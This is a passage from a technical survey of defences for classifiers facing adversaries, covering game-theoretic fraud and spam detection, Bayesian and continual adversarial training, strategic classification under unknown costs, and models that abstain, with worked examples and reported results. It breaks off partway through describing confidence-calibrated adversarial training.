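A defender has a huge number of classifiers to choose from. With twenty yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, and a classifier can label each of them either way, so the number of possible classifiers is 2 to the power of about a million. Most earlier games restricted the defender to a convenient family, such as linear classifiers. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) allows every classifier and still reduces the problem to finding one number for each attacker type. It builds on Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in which the defender knows the attacker's payoffs.

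In this game, a fixed share $p_a$ of the traffic consists of attacks, and type $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the attackers. An attacker of type $i$ who sends input $v$ gains $U_i(v)$ if the defender misses it and loses $D_i(v)$ if the defender catches it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Normal traffic produces input $v$ with probability $P_0(v)$, and the defender loses $C(v)$ for a false alarm on it.

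The first simplification is to stop thinking about classifiers. If the defender chooses among classifiers at random, an attacker cares only about $\pi(v)$, the probability that the chosen one flags $v$. The expected gain from sending $v$ is then

$$U_i(v) - \pi(v)\,\big(U_i(v) + D_i(v)\big)$$

This still leaves a million numbers, one per input. The second simplification relies on the attacker having no influence over the loss from false alarms. Adding that loss to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's choices, but it makes the two sides' payoffs exact opposites. The equilibrium plan is therefore a min-max plan, with the worst case taken over what each attacker type does and the average taken over types.

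Now suppose the defender decides to let type $i$ gain at most $G_i$. The expected gain above stays within that limit only if $\pi(v)$ is at least $(U_i(v) - G_i)/(U_i(v) + D_i(v))$. Flagging more often than necessary only adds false alarms, so the defender should use the smallest probability that satisfies every type's limit:

$$\pi_G(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{U_i(v) - G_i}{U_i(v) + D_i(v)}\right\}$$

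The limits $G_1, \dots, G_m$ determine everything else. The defender chooses them to minimise

$$p_a \sum_i p_i G_i + (1 - p_a)\sum_v C(v)\,P_0(v)\,\pi_G(v)$$

which is a convex function of $m$ numbers. To carry out the plan, the defender draws a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 at random for each input and flags the input if $\pi_G(v) \ge t$.

A small example with two equally likely types of attacker shows how the types interact. Attacks are 10% of traffic. Of the normal traffic, 20% looks like A, 50% looks like B, and the rest is useless to both types. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and a detected attack gains nothing. If undetected, a type 1 attacker gains 10 from A and 2 from B, while a type 2 attacker gains 2 from A and 6 from B.

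If the defender flags nothing, type 1 takes 10 and type 2 takes 6, for an expected loss of $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$. Raising the probability of flagging A from 0 to 1 would add $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ in false-alarm losses but prevent $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.5$ in attack losses if type 1 kept using A, so flagging A is worthwhile. But once the probability reaches 0.8, type 1 expects only 2 from A and can get the same from B, so flagging A more often has no further benefit. Flagging B all the time would add 0.45 in false-alarm losses and prevent only 0.3 in losses from type 2. Raising both probabilities together, so that type 1 gains nothing by switching, would also add more in false-alarm losses than it prevented in attack losses.

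The best plan is therefore to flag A with probability 0.8 and never flag B. Attacks add $0.1 \times (0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 6) = 0.4$ to the expected loss and false alarms add $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.144$, for a total of 0.544. The formula gives the same plan, since limits of 2 and 6 require a flagging probability of $(10-2)/10 = 0.8$ for A and 0 for B.

A defender who is sure of facing type 2 flags only B, two thirds of the time, the rate at which type 2 would switch to A. This leaves type 1 free to take 10 from A. If the types are in fact equally likely, the defender loses 0.6 to attacks and 0.3 to false alarms, and the total of 0.9 is more than it would lose by flagging nothing.

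| Plan | Types equally likely | All type 1 | All type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Flag A with probability 0.8 | 0.544 | 0.344 | 0.744 |
| Flag B with probability 2/3 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Flag all of A and B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The last row shows the plan of a defender who prepares for the worse of the two types. This plan stops every attack and keeps the loss at or below 0.63, but it flags 70% of normal traffic.

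In equilibrium, type 1 also has to mix its attacks, because the defender would want to flag A every time if type 1 always used it, and flagging A would be a waste if type 1 never did. Type 1 uses A 36% of the time, because the expected loss from missing those attacks, $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.36 \times 10 = 0.18$, then equals the loss from false alarms on A.

The defender can estimate the share of attacks, the mix of attacker types and the normal traffic from past cases, but has to know each type's payoffs. In a random game with four types and 524,288 possible inputs, Roussillon and Loiseau came close to the best possible loss with a sample of 100 cases. They also applied the method to 284,807 real card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They assumed one type of thief, who gains the full amount of an undetected payment. The formula lets all payments below a threshold $G$ through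 and flags a larger payment of amount $A$ with probability $1 - G/A$, so every theft above $G$ has the same expected return.

How often the plan flagged a payment depended heavily on the cost of a false alarm. It flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time when blocking a good payment cost the bank 0.6% of the payment's amount, and about 10% of the time when it cost 7.4%. The normal payments were real, but the thieves were modeled. The model also holds the share of attacks fixed, so it leaves out thieves who try again after a payment is blocked.

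### Several equally good replies

Under the best plan in the example, a type 1 thief gains 2 from either A or B. This tie is harmless because the bank loses 2 either way, but it would matter if the bank's loss differed from the thief's gain. Suppose each type 1 attack through B still gains the thief 2 but costs the bank 7, because the bank has to repair the account. If the type 1 thief chooses A, the bank loses 0.544 as before. If the thief chooses B, the bank loses 0.794.

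Games in which the defender moves first and the attacker replies are bilevel problems, because one optimisation sits inside another. An optimistic bilevel model assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the reply the defender prefers. A pessimistic one assumes the opposite:

$$\min_{d}\; \max_{a \in R(d)} L(d, a)$$

Here $d$ is the defender's plan, $R(d)$ is the set of replies that are equally good for the attacker, and $L$ is the defender's loss. This is much milder than the ordinary min-max problem, where the attacker may choose any reply. In a pessimistic model, the attacker pursues its own goal first and hurts the defender only when doing so doesn't interfere with that goal.

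The pessimistic model changes the plan very little in this case. If the bank flags A with probability 0.79, type 1 expects 2.1 from A and strictly prefers it to B, and the bank's loss is 0.547. Raising the probability toward 0.8 lowers the loss toward 0.544, but at exactly 0.8 the loss jumps to 0.794. The pessimistic problem therefore has no best plan, because any probability just below 0.8 can be improved on by one slightly closer to it. This is one reason such problems are awkward to solve.

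The margin of 0.01 would be too small in practice, because it only works if the bank knows that B is worth 2 to the thief. If B might be worth 2.2, the bank has to keep the probability below 0.78. Pessimistic models handle ties between known payoffs, but a defender who is unsure of the payoffs still needs a way to represent that uncertainty.

### Dropping the shared prior

Harsanyi's games assume that both sides' beliefs come from the same prior and that each side knows the other is using it. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) calls this unrealistic in security, because attackers try to hide information. Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption by advising only one side, here the defender. The defender forecasts what the attacker will do and chooses the best response to that forecast, rather than looking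 for an equilibrium.

To forecast the attack, the defender puts a probability distribution on the attacker's gains and on the attacker's beliefs about the defence. A computer draws one set of gains and beliefs from this distribution, finds the best attack for an attacker who has them, and repeats this many times. If adding a harmless word is the best attack in 600 of 1,000 draws, the defender gives that attack a probability of 60%.

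The classifier then uses the forecast in Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all email is spam, and the word "meeting" appears in 30% of legitimate messages but only 5% of unaltered spam. For a message containing the word, an ordinary filter calculates the probability of spam as $0.05/0.35$, or 14%. If 60% of the spammers whose messages lack the word would add it, then it appears in $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 62\%$ of the spam that arrives, and the probability of spam becomes $0.62/0.92$, or 67%.

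Ríos Insua and colleagues report a test of this method on Spambase, with an attacker who adds one good word to each spam message. The attack lowered a standard filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%. The filter that modelled the attacker was 91.9% accurate and missed 17.7% of the spam. It beat the standard filter even on clean email, so some of its advantage probably comes from something other than forecasting the attack well. The researchers suggest that allowing for an attacker makes the filter less prone to overfitting.

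The hardest part of the forecast is estimating the attacker's beliefs about the defender. When the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, the attacker's best move depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Adversarial risk analysis follows this chain for as long as the defender has information about the next step, then puts a deliberately vague distribution on the last one. Where to stop is a matter of judgement, so two competent analysts could stop at different points and get different forecasts.

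Assuming a shared prior does less harm in some games than this criticism suggests. In the two-type example, the attackers' gains are the defender's losses, so the defender can lose at most 0.544 on average with that mix of types, whatever the attackers believe. An attacker with mistaken beliefs can only do worse. The assumption matters more when the two sides' goals are not opposed, since an attacker's mistake can then hurt both.

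### The attack as a random channel

These methods suit spam filters and fraud detectors that face a manageable list of attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, October 2025) extended the approach to neural networks. It describes the attacker as a random channel, a distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over the altered inputs $x'$ that might replace the original $x$. The channel can depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, which allows for an attacker who knows them. It can be plain noise, a standard attack with random settings, a mixture of several attacks, or a second network that learns to attack the first.

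The defence in training teaches the network to predict the right label from the altered input, averaged over the channel. Leaving aside a term that keeps the distribution over parameters close to its prior, the training objective is to minimise

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i, \theta)}\big[\ell(f(x';\theta), y_i)\big]$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses a maximum over the perturbation set instead of this average. Arce and colleagues prove that it is a limiting case of their method. In this case, the channel puts all its probability on the worst input in the set, which amounts to a prior with no uncertainty about what the attacker will do. The method also treats all parameter values as equally likely beforehand and keeps only the best-fitting one.

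The defence applied at prediction time leaves training unchanged. For each input that arrives, it averages the network's predictions for the clean inputs that the channel could have turned into that input, weighting each by how likely it is to be the original. In practice, these candidates are examples from the training data. Randomised smoothing is the special case in which the channel adds Gaussian noise, every clean input is equally likely beforehand, and the network has a single set of parameters.

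Arce and colleagues tested both defences on handwritten digits, using Bayesian neural networks, whose parameters have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The attacker could change an image by a straight-line distance of up to 2. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly.

| Defence | Unchanged images | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
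| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks plus random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of attacks and noise | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a learned network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Defence in use, adaptive version | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The defence applied during use did best against the stronger attack but lost accuracy on unchanged images, because averaging over other examples blurs the prediction. It also took about 2.5 seconds to classify one digit, even though it compared each image with only 100 training examples. An ordinary Bayesian network took 1.6 milliseconds. The mixture defence less than doubled the time for each training step and added no time after training.

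The gap between adversarial training and the random channels is harder to interpret. The adversarial training here used one-step attacks, which are much weaker than the repeated attacks of Mądry and colleagues, so the result does not show that random channels beat adversarial training at its best. The fairest comparison is with the third row, where the network also trained on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks, but with noise added to the attacks. Its accuracy under the 50-step attack was 67%, compared with 14% without the noise. Arce and colleagues attribute the improvement to modelling uncertainty. The noise may simply stop the network from adapting to one predictable attack, which would be useful but has little to do with what the defender believes about attackers.

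Results on predicting numbers were also mixed. On wine quality scores, the 50-step attack raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. Under the same attack, the error was 6.5 with adversarial training and 0.9 with the learned channel. On California house prices, the error under attack was 0.43 for the undefended network, slightly worse at 0.52 with the mixture defence, and 1.69 with adversarial training. The high error with adversarial training is another sign that this version of it was a weak baseline.

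### Who supplies the prior

A defender often does not need precise probabilities for each type of attacker. In the two-type example, flagging A with probability 0.8 is the best plan whenever type 1 makes up more than 28.5% of attackers, so a defender who cannot say whether the share is 40% or 90% can still choose correctly. Between about 16% and 28.5%, the best plan is to flag all of A and B, and below about 16% it is to flag only B. This partly answers the fair objection that nobody knows these probabilities and that a worst-case analysis is better than a precise answer based on invented numbers.

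These ranges also show that the worst-case plan is the best plan when the prior probability of type 1 is between 16% and 28.5%, so a defender who flags everything is acting as if the mix were in that range. The two approaches still differ, because the worst-case plan loses 0.63 whatever the mix, while the plan for equal types loses 0.744 if every attacker is type 2. A defender who could not withstand a bad year may reasonably accept a higher expected loss in exchange for the guarantee.

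A prior can also come from data. One version of Roussillon and Loiseau's method starts with no knowledge of the mix and adjusts the limits $G_i$ after each case. Over $T$ cases, its average excess loss compared with the best fixed plan shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs. The defender must find out afterwards whether each input was an attack and of which type, including the attacks the method missed. This is plausible for card fraud, where customers report payments they did not make, but much less so for intrusions that are never discovered.

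Learning from past cases is difficult because the defence changes who attacks. The best plan in the example leaves type 1 with a gain of 2 and type 2 with a gain of 6, which gives criminals a reason to become type 2. If enough of them do, type 1's share falls below 28.5% and the plan is no longer the best. A method that keeps updating can follow this change, unlike a prior estimated once from last year's fraud.

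There is little evidence about what happens when the prior is wrong, because the researchers simulated the attackers in all these experiments. In the closest thing to a test, Arce and colleagues trained a mixture defence on one-step attacks of size 1, and it still classified 70% of digits correctly under 50-step attacks of size 2. That is encouraging, although both kinds of attack follow the same network's gradients. A more convincing test would set the prior from one year of a bank's fraud records, measure losses on the next year's fraud, and compare them with the losses under a worst-case plan with the same budget for false alarms.

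Even that would not help with an attacker whom nobody thought to list. Suppose a third type can gain 8 from the 30% of traffic that looks like neither A nor B. No plan in the table flags that traffic, so each such attack causes the full loss of 8. Leaving a type out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, however many attacks the defender sees. Using a set of possible attackers instead of a prior removes the need to guess how common each one is, but the set still has to include the actual attacker.

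## Learning when the set of possible attacks is unknown

A defender may not have a set of perturbations to train against or a list of possible attackers to put a prior on. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. The makers of an ad blocker know the ads will change again but not how. They can try to build a model that resists changes it has never seen, or wait for the new attack and update the model quickly.

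### How far protection carries over

Preparing for unknown attacks would be easy if training against one kind of change protected a model against the others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They trained 48 models against various attacks and scored them on six attacks that differ from the usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes, including artificial fog, artificial snow and a warping of the image. A score of 100 means a model did as well as the best model trained against that attack.

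An undefended model averaged 14 on the six attacks. Training against $\ell_2$ changes raised the average to 50.7 at best, and adding $\ell_\infty$ changes raised it only to 50.9 while doubling the computation. Models trained on the attack they faced scored above 80. Training harder against the standard $\ell_\infty$ attack could even make a model less robust to the others. When Kang and colleagues doubled the largest $\ell_\infty$ change used in training from 8 to 16, the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 82.6 to 89.1, but the average on the six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 37.5, a decline that a test of only $\ell_\infty$ robustness would have missed.

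The problem persists in recent work. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CIFAR10 network trained against $\ell_2$ changes classified 69.7% of images correctly under an $\ell_2$ attack but 2.1% under a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, ranks resistance to many attacks at once as the field's most important gap. It cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst attack. This is possible because random guesses don't depend on the image, so an attack can't affect them.

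Training on more attacks does not always help, because training on one attack can reduce robustness to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change the image in other ways, but that training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

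Results for text filters are somewhat more encouraging. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a spam filter built on the language model BERT against two tricks, inserting extra characters and inserting invisible ones. On five unseen tricks that also rearrange or replace ordinary text, it came within 2.3 percentage points of a filter trained on every trick. On homoglyphs, which are lookalike letters from other alphabets and were also unseen, it caught 79.7% of spam, while the filter trained on every trick caught 99.5%.

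Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over within a class of attacks but not well between classes. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that homoglyphs may remain the biggest weakness mainly because they were such a strong attack to begin with. Before any adversarial training, the filter caught only 41.3% of homoglyph spam, but it caught at least 94% of spam altered by each of the five similar tricks, which left little to gain. Training on the two other tricks closed about two thirds of the gap on homoglyphs and only half of the gap on added spaces, one of the five similar tricks.

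### Learning from an attack oracle

These experiments don't show what a learner could achieve in principle without knowing the perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that can get information about the set only by querying an attack oracle. The learner sends the oracle a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that no allowed change causes an error or returns a change that does. The learner chooses from a fixed family of classifiers, and the simplest results assume that at least one of them makes no errors under any allowed change.

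Their basic algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with any classifier in the family and a set of training examples.
2. Ask the oracle to attack the current classifier on each example in turn.
3. Whenever an attack succeeds, add the changed input and its correct label to a permanent list, and update the classifier using the whole list.
4. Stop after a complete pass in which no attack succeeds.

This resembles adversarial training, except that the learner never discards an old attack. The procedure stops because each successful attack is a mistake by the learner, and for some families the number of mistakes is limited. The Littlestone dimension of a family is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner that updates after each mistake. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with a perfect oracle can succeed for every perturbation set exactly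 when this dimension is finite. The basic algorithm needs training examples in proportion to this dimension. A more elaborate algorithm avoids that dependence and can learn many families from far fewer examples, but it may query the oracle many more times.

Suppose a filter blocks messages whose score reaches a cut-off, and the cut-off can take 1,024 values. Spammers can lower the scores of spam, and vandals can raise the scores of legitimate mail, but some unknown cut-off still separates the two. If the learner always picks the middle of the remaining values, each successful attack rules out at least half of them, so at most ten attacks can succeed. If the cut-off can be any real number, the halving never ends, so there is no limit on the number of successful attacks.

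A learner that knows the perturbation set doesn't have this problem, because it can learn any family with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way). Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, so not knowing the perturbation set can make even one of the simplest families impossible to learn.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the dimension is always finite in practice, but that may not help much. A cut-off stored in 32 bits allows at most 32 successful attacks. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the same halving argument gives a limit of 32 million.

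In the online version, the learner has released its classifier and faces a real attacker who knows it. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input, learns its true label and updates the classifier. The Littlestone dimension limits the total number of successful attacks, for any perturbation set and an attacker of any skill. For cut-offs, no learner can do much better, even if it knows exactly what unaltered messages look like. For classifier families in general, the proven minimum number of successful attacks is far below this limit, so better methods may exist for some families.

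A perfect oracle is much harder to obtain than a real attacker. Building one requires knowledge of the perturbation set, which the defender lacks, and finding the worst change is generally intractable even for simple sets. A developer who wants to finish training before release will have to use an imperfect attack algorithm, such as projected gradient descent. Montasser and colleagues show that the learner can then keep updating until one classifier withstands enough attacks in a row. This guarantees a low error rate against future attacks by the same algorithm, but a stronger algorithm may still find errors within the same perturbation set. How to extend the guarantee to a different attacker is an open question.

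### When the assumed cost is wrong

In strategic classification, the cost of changing features determines which changes people can make. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, consider a learner that does not know this cost and must choose one classifier without trial runs. They prove that with any error in the assumed cost, however small, a classifier that should be perfect can do no better than random guessing on some population.

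An example shows why. Suppose 30% of applicants are qualified and score 51, while the rest score 49. The lender believes that each extra point costs a tenth of what a loan is worth, so people will raise their scores by up to 10 points. It sets the pass mark at 60, which it expects only the qualified to reach. If people can actually raise their scores by 12 points, the unqualified pass too, and the lender is wrong about 70% of applicants. If they can raise them by only 8, the qualified fail and the lender is wrong about 30%. If the unqualified scored 49.9 and the qualified 50.1, misjudging the limit by little more than a tenth of a point would cause the same errors.

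Real populations are more spread out, which reduces the effect. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also derive the extra error when the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If each group's centre is two standard deviations from the best boundary, a learner that knows the cost misclassifies 2.3% of people. This rises to 8% if the learner's estimate of how far people will move is off by one standard deviation, and to 25% if it is off by two.

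A learner can easily make a large error in predicting how far people will move to gain acceptance when moving takes little effort, because the maximum distance is inversely proportional to the effort per point. If acceptance is worth 1 and each point takes effort equivalent to 0.01, people will move up to 100 points. A learner that estimates the effort at 0.02 per point expects them to move no more than 50.

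Assuming that people can change their features as easily as is plausible is the safe choice in a security problem where all such changes are hostile. But in other problems, such as lending, qualified people also change their features, and this corrects errors that the classifier would otherwise make. A lender who raises the pass mark to be cautious may put it out of qualified applicants' reach.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead have the learner choose a set $\mathcal{C}$ of plausible costs and solve

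$$\min_{\beta}\;\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; R^{c}(\beta)$$

where $\beta$ is a linear classifier and $R^c(\beta)$ is its expected loss when people respond under cost $c$. The search for the worst cost sounds difficult, because a cost function can treat each feature differently. For a linear classifier, however, the cost matters only through the largest amount by which people can raise their score, so the learner needs to search over a single number. With a suitable substitute for the error rate, the algorithm approaches the best worst-case loss at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

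In the lending example, suppose the lender knows only that people can move between 8 and 12 points. The min-max plan is to set the mark just above 61, such as at 61.5. Unqualified applicants can never reach it, and qualified applicants can if they are able to move at least 10.5 points. The worst-case error is 30%, compared with 70% for a mark of 60. That is still no better than rejecting everyone, so the min-max plan reduces the harm from not knowing how far people can move but doesn't eliminate it.

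The plan also offers no guarantee if the true cost lies outside the set. If people can move 14 points, the unqualified reach 61.5 and the error is 70% again. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that, given suitable smoothness, performance would decline gradually as the true cost moves away from the set, but they have not proved it. A larger set is more likely to contain the true cost but generally raises the worst-case loss.

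### Learning which changes are possible

Some changes can't be described by a cost per point. A loan applicant might open another credit card or find a better-paid job, and the lender may not know which of these is easy for the applicant. A manipulation graph represents such choices. Each node is a possible set of features, and an arrow from $x$ to $x'$ means that a person with features $x$ can change them to $x'$. A rejected person follows an arrow if it leads to acceptance, and otherwise keeps the same features.

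Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, study a learner that does not know the graph but has a finite list $\mathcal{G}$ of candidates. If the true graph is on the list and some classifier in the family is perfect under it, the number of training cases needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ is roughly

$$\frac{d\,\log k + k\,\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon}$$

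where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family and $k$ is the largest number of arrows leaving any node. The logarithm makes long lists affordable, since squaring the number of candidates only doubles the second term. Some dependence on $\log|\mathcal{G}|$ is unavoidable.

The learner looks for a graph and a classifier that together explain the data, and among such pairs it chooses one whose graph has the fewest arrows. Agreeing with every observed change is not enough, because a graph with every possible arrow would always agree but would also allow changes that nobody can make.

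Collecting the data could be very expensive. During training, the learner accepts every set of features except the applicant's current one, so the applicant has to change something to be accepted, which reveals an arrow. A lender who did this would approve almost anyone who could alter their application.

The timing of information matters even more when the learner has to make real decisions as it goes. If it sees each person's original features before choosing a rule and the changed features afterwards, it can design the rule so that certain mistakes eliminate at least half of the remaining graphs. With a million candidate graphs, not knowing the right one then adds about 20 mistakes. If the learner sees both sets of features only after choosing the rule, some cases with a million graphs and a million classifiers force every deterministic learner to make at least 999,999 mistakes.

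Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker result for the case where the true graph is not on the list. With enough training data, the learner's error is at most about $k$ times that of the best available pair of graph and classifier. This bound is useful if people have two or three options and the list contains a good approximation of the true graph, but it is too loose to be informative if they have hundreds of options.

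### Updating as attacks appear

For neural networks, Dai and colleagues set a target that gives the defender a fixed grace period after a new attack appears. During this period, the model's loss only has to stay within a loose limit. Afterwards, it has to stay within a stricter limit on all the attacks known so far. A defender can fail by starting out too weak, by recovering too slowly or by forgetting old attacks while learning new ones.

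Their method begins with adversarial training on the first known attack, then trains the model briefly on each new one. Both stages add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell\big(h(\tilde x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \big\|h(x') - h(x_i)\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of example $x_i$, $C(x_i)$ is the perturbation set of the attack in use, and $h$ gives the network's scores for each label before the network converts them to probabilities. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages large changes in these scores when the input changes, whether or not the label changes.

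Dai and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the model's scores, plus a term for sampling error. Training can shrink the known attack's part of that sum but can't measure an unseen attack's part, so evidence that the penalty helps before a new attack appears has to come from experiments.

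In their main experiment on CIFAR10, the defender first knew only about $\ell_2$ changes, then learned of the spatial attack, $\ell_\infty$ changes and an attack that shifts colours, in that order. Each update lasted ten passes through the data and mixed old attacks with the new one, favouring those that caused more errors. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever of the four attacks works best on each image.

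| Training | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | $\ell_\infty$ | Colour | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ only | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| $\ell_2$ only, with penalty | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| After three updates | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| After three updates, with penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

The penalty also reduced forgetting. When the researchers updated the first model on the spatial attack alone, its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack fell by 24 points without the penalty and by 8 with it.

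Training a new model on all four attacks from the start gave a slightly better worst-case accuracy of 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the initial training and three updates. Each update took about three hours, which is the time that would matter most to a defender who has to respond to a new attack. On two other image collections, training from scratch worked better than updating, and Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best in general.

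### Preparing or adapting

In the table, the penalty alone raised worst-case accuracy from 1.2% to 31.3% before the defender had seen any of the three later attacks. Three updates without the penalty raised it to 29.4%. By this rough comparison, preparing for unseen attacks helped about as much as adapting to them, without having to wait for them to occur. Doing both raised accuracy by only a few more points.

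The results were less favourable when Dai and colleagues tested their initial models, before any updates, on a wider range of twelve attacks. Without a penalty, the worst-case accuracy was about 1% or less, and no version of the penalty raised it above 8.4%. Preparing works if future attacks resemble the known ones closely enough, which the defender cannot check beforehand. If they do not, the defender has to adapt, and the first attacks will cause losses before that happens.

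Those losses are tolerable when each one is small and the defender soon finds out about it and can update the model before many more occur. Spam filtering meets these conditions fairly well. A missed message does the recipient little harm, many recipients report it, and training on homoglyphs raised the SMS filter's detection rate for them to 99.5%.

Slow updates weaken the online guarantee, which assumes that the learner corrects itself after every successful attack. If a filter updates once a day, a spammer can reuse a successful trick until the next update, so the Littlestone dimension limits the number of days on which spam gets through rather than the number of spam messages. There is no useful limit on the number of intrusions that nobody discovers.

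The defender also has to learn enough from the losses. Dai and colleagues assume that the defender has the attack algorithm, as it might when a research group publishes one, and can generate unlimited training examples. But the victims of a new fraud provide only a few examples, and somebody has to work out the method behind them before this kind of training can start.

In other fields, even one failure may be too many. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld mention environmental conservation, where a single bad round could do great harm, and vaccination during an epidemic, where the first policy has to work. In education, experimenting on students to see how they respond to different tests may be unethical. A defender in these fields has good reason to accept the lower average performance of a min-max plan, and to work harder to make the set of possibilities large enough.

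Most other applications fall in between, and existing experiments provide little evidence about them because researchers chose both the attacks and their order. A better test would replay several years of real spam or fraud in the order it arrived and count each defence's losses before every update. It should also include defences that can reject inputs, such as confidence-calibrated adversarial training, because a model that has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs and rejects them may avoid some of the first losses without having been trained on the attack.

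## Letting the model decline to answer

A model that can reject inputs only has to avoid accepting a wrong label for an attack, rather than always find the right one, and it can leave doubtful inputs to a person or a slower system. This is attractive when nobody can list the attacks in advance, because noticing that an input is strange may be easier than working out what it was before the attacker altered it.

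Rejection makes it harder for an attacker to cause a wrong answer, but easier to prevent a right one, as the two-feature classifier from earlier shows. The input $(1, 0.5)$ has a score of 1.5, and its label flips once the attacker can move each feature by more than 0.5. Suppose the classifier now rejects every input with a score between −1.2 and 1.2. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker has to push the score below −1.2, which takes a change of more than 0.9 per feature, 0.4 more than before. But a change of 0.1 per feature is now enough to get the input rejected, so the attacker can prevent the right answer with a change 0.4 smaller than before.

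### A contest for models that make no confident mistakes

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set the goal of models that never make confident mistakes. Their example is a home assistant that thinks its owner has asked it to text a sensitive message. It can ask if it is unsure of the recipient, but if it is confident and wrong, it sends the message to a stranger. They also wanted to stop limiting attackers to small changes.

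One proposed contest had a deliberately easy task. For any image, a defence had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would get the full code and the trained model, and could submit any picture. They would win if the model gave the wrong label to a picture that every human judge considered an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. The defence could abstain on all the attackers' pictures, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary ones correctly. Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days.

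The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks and posted the scores on the project's page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Each score is a model's accuracy when it answers for 80% of the images. An ordinary network scored 100% on clean images, 92.2% on rotated and shifted ones, and 1.6% under an attack that made small pixel changes. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on every test. The organisers wrote that they were checking it and preparing to launch the full contest.

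The contest seems to have ended there. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates this notice to April 2020, and the index lists the last change to the project's files as September 2020. The perfect score is weak evidence that the goal is achievable, because the warm-up attacks were known in advance. Brown and colleagues had expected "uninteresting" defences to beat the warm-up by fitting those three attacks.

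### Training a network to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to make networks reject attacks not seen in training. They suspected that ordinary adversarial training works poorly against such attacks because it requires high confidence in the right label throughout the perturbation set. Low confidence is reasonable for almost any input far from the data, so a network whose confidence falls towards the edge of the set may well have low confidence beyond it too.

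Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) changes two parts of the usual procedure, the attack and the target. Each training step works as follows.

1. Take a random batch of examples and set half of them aside to attack.
2. For each of these, search for the allowed change that gives the most confidence to any single wrong label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

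3. Calculate how much of the true label to keep, given the size of the change:

$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

4. Mix the true label with a uniform distribution over all $K$ labels:

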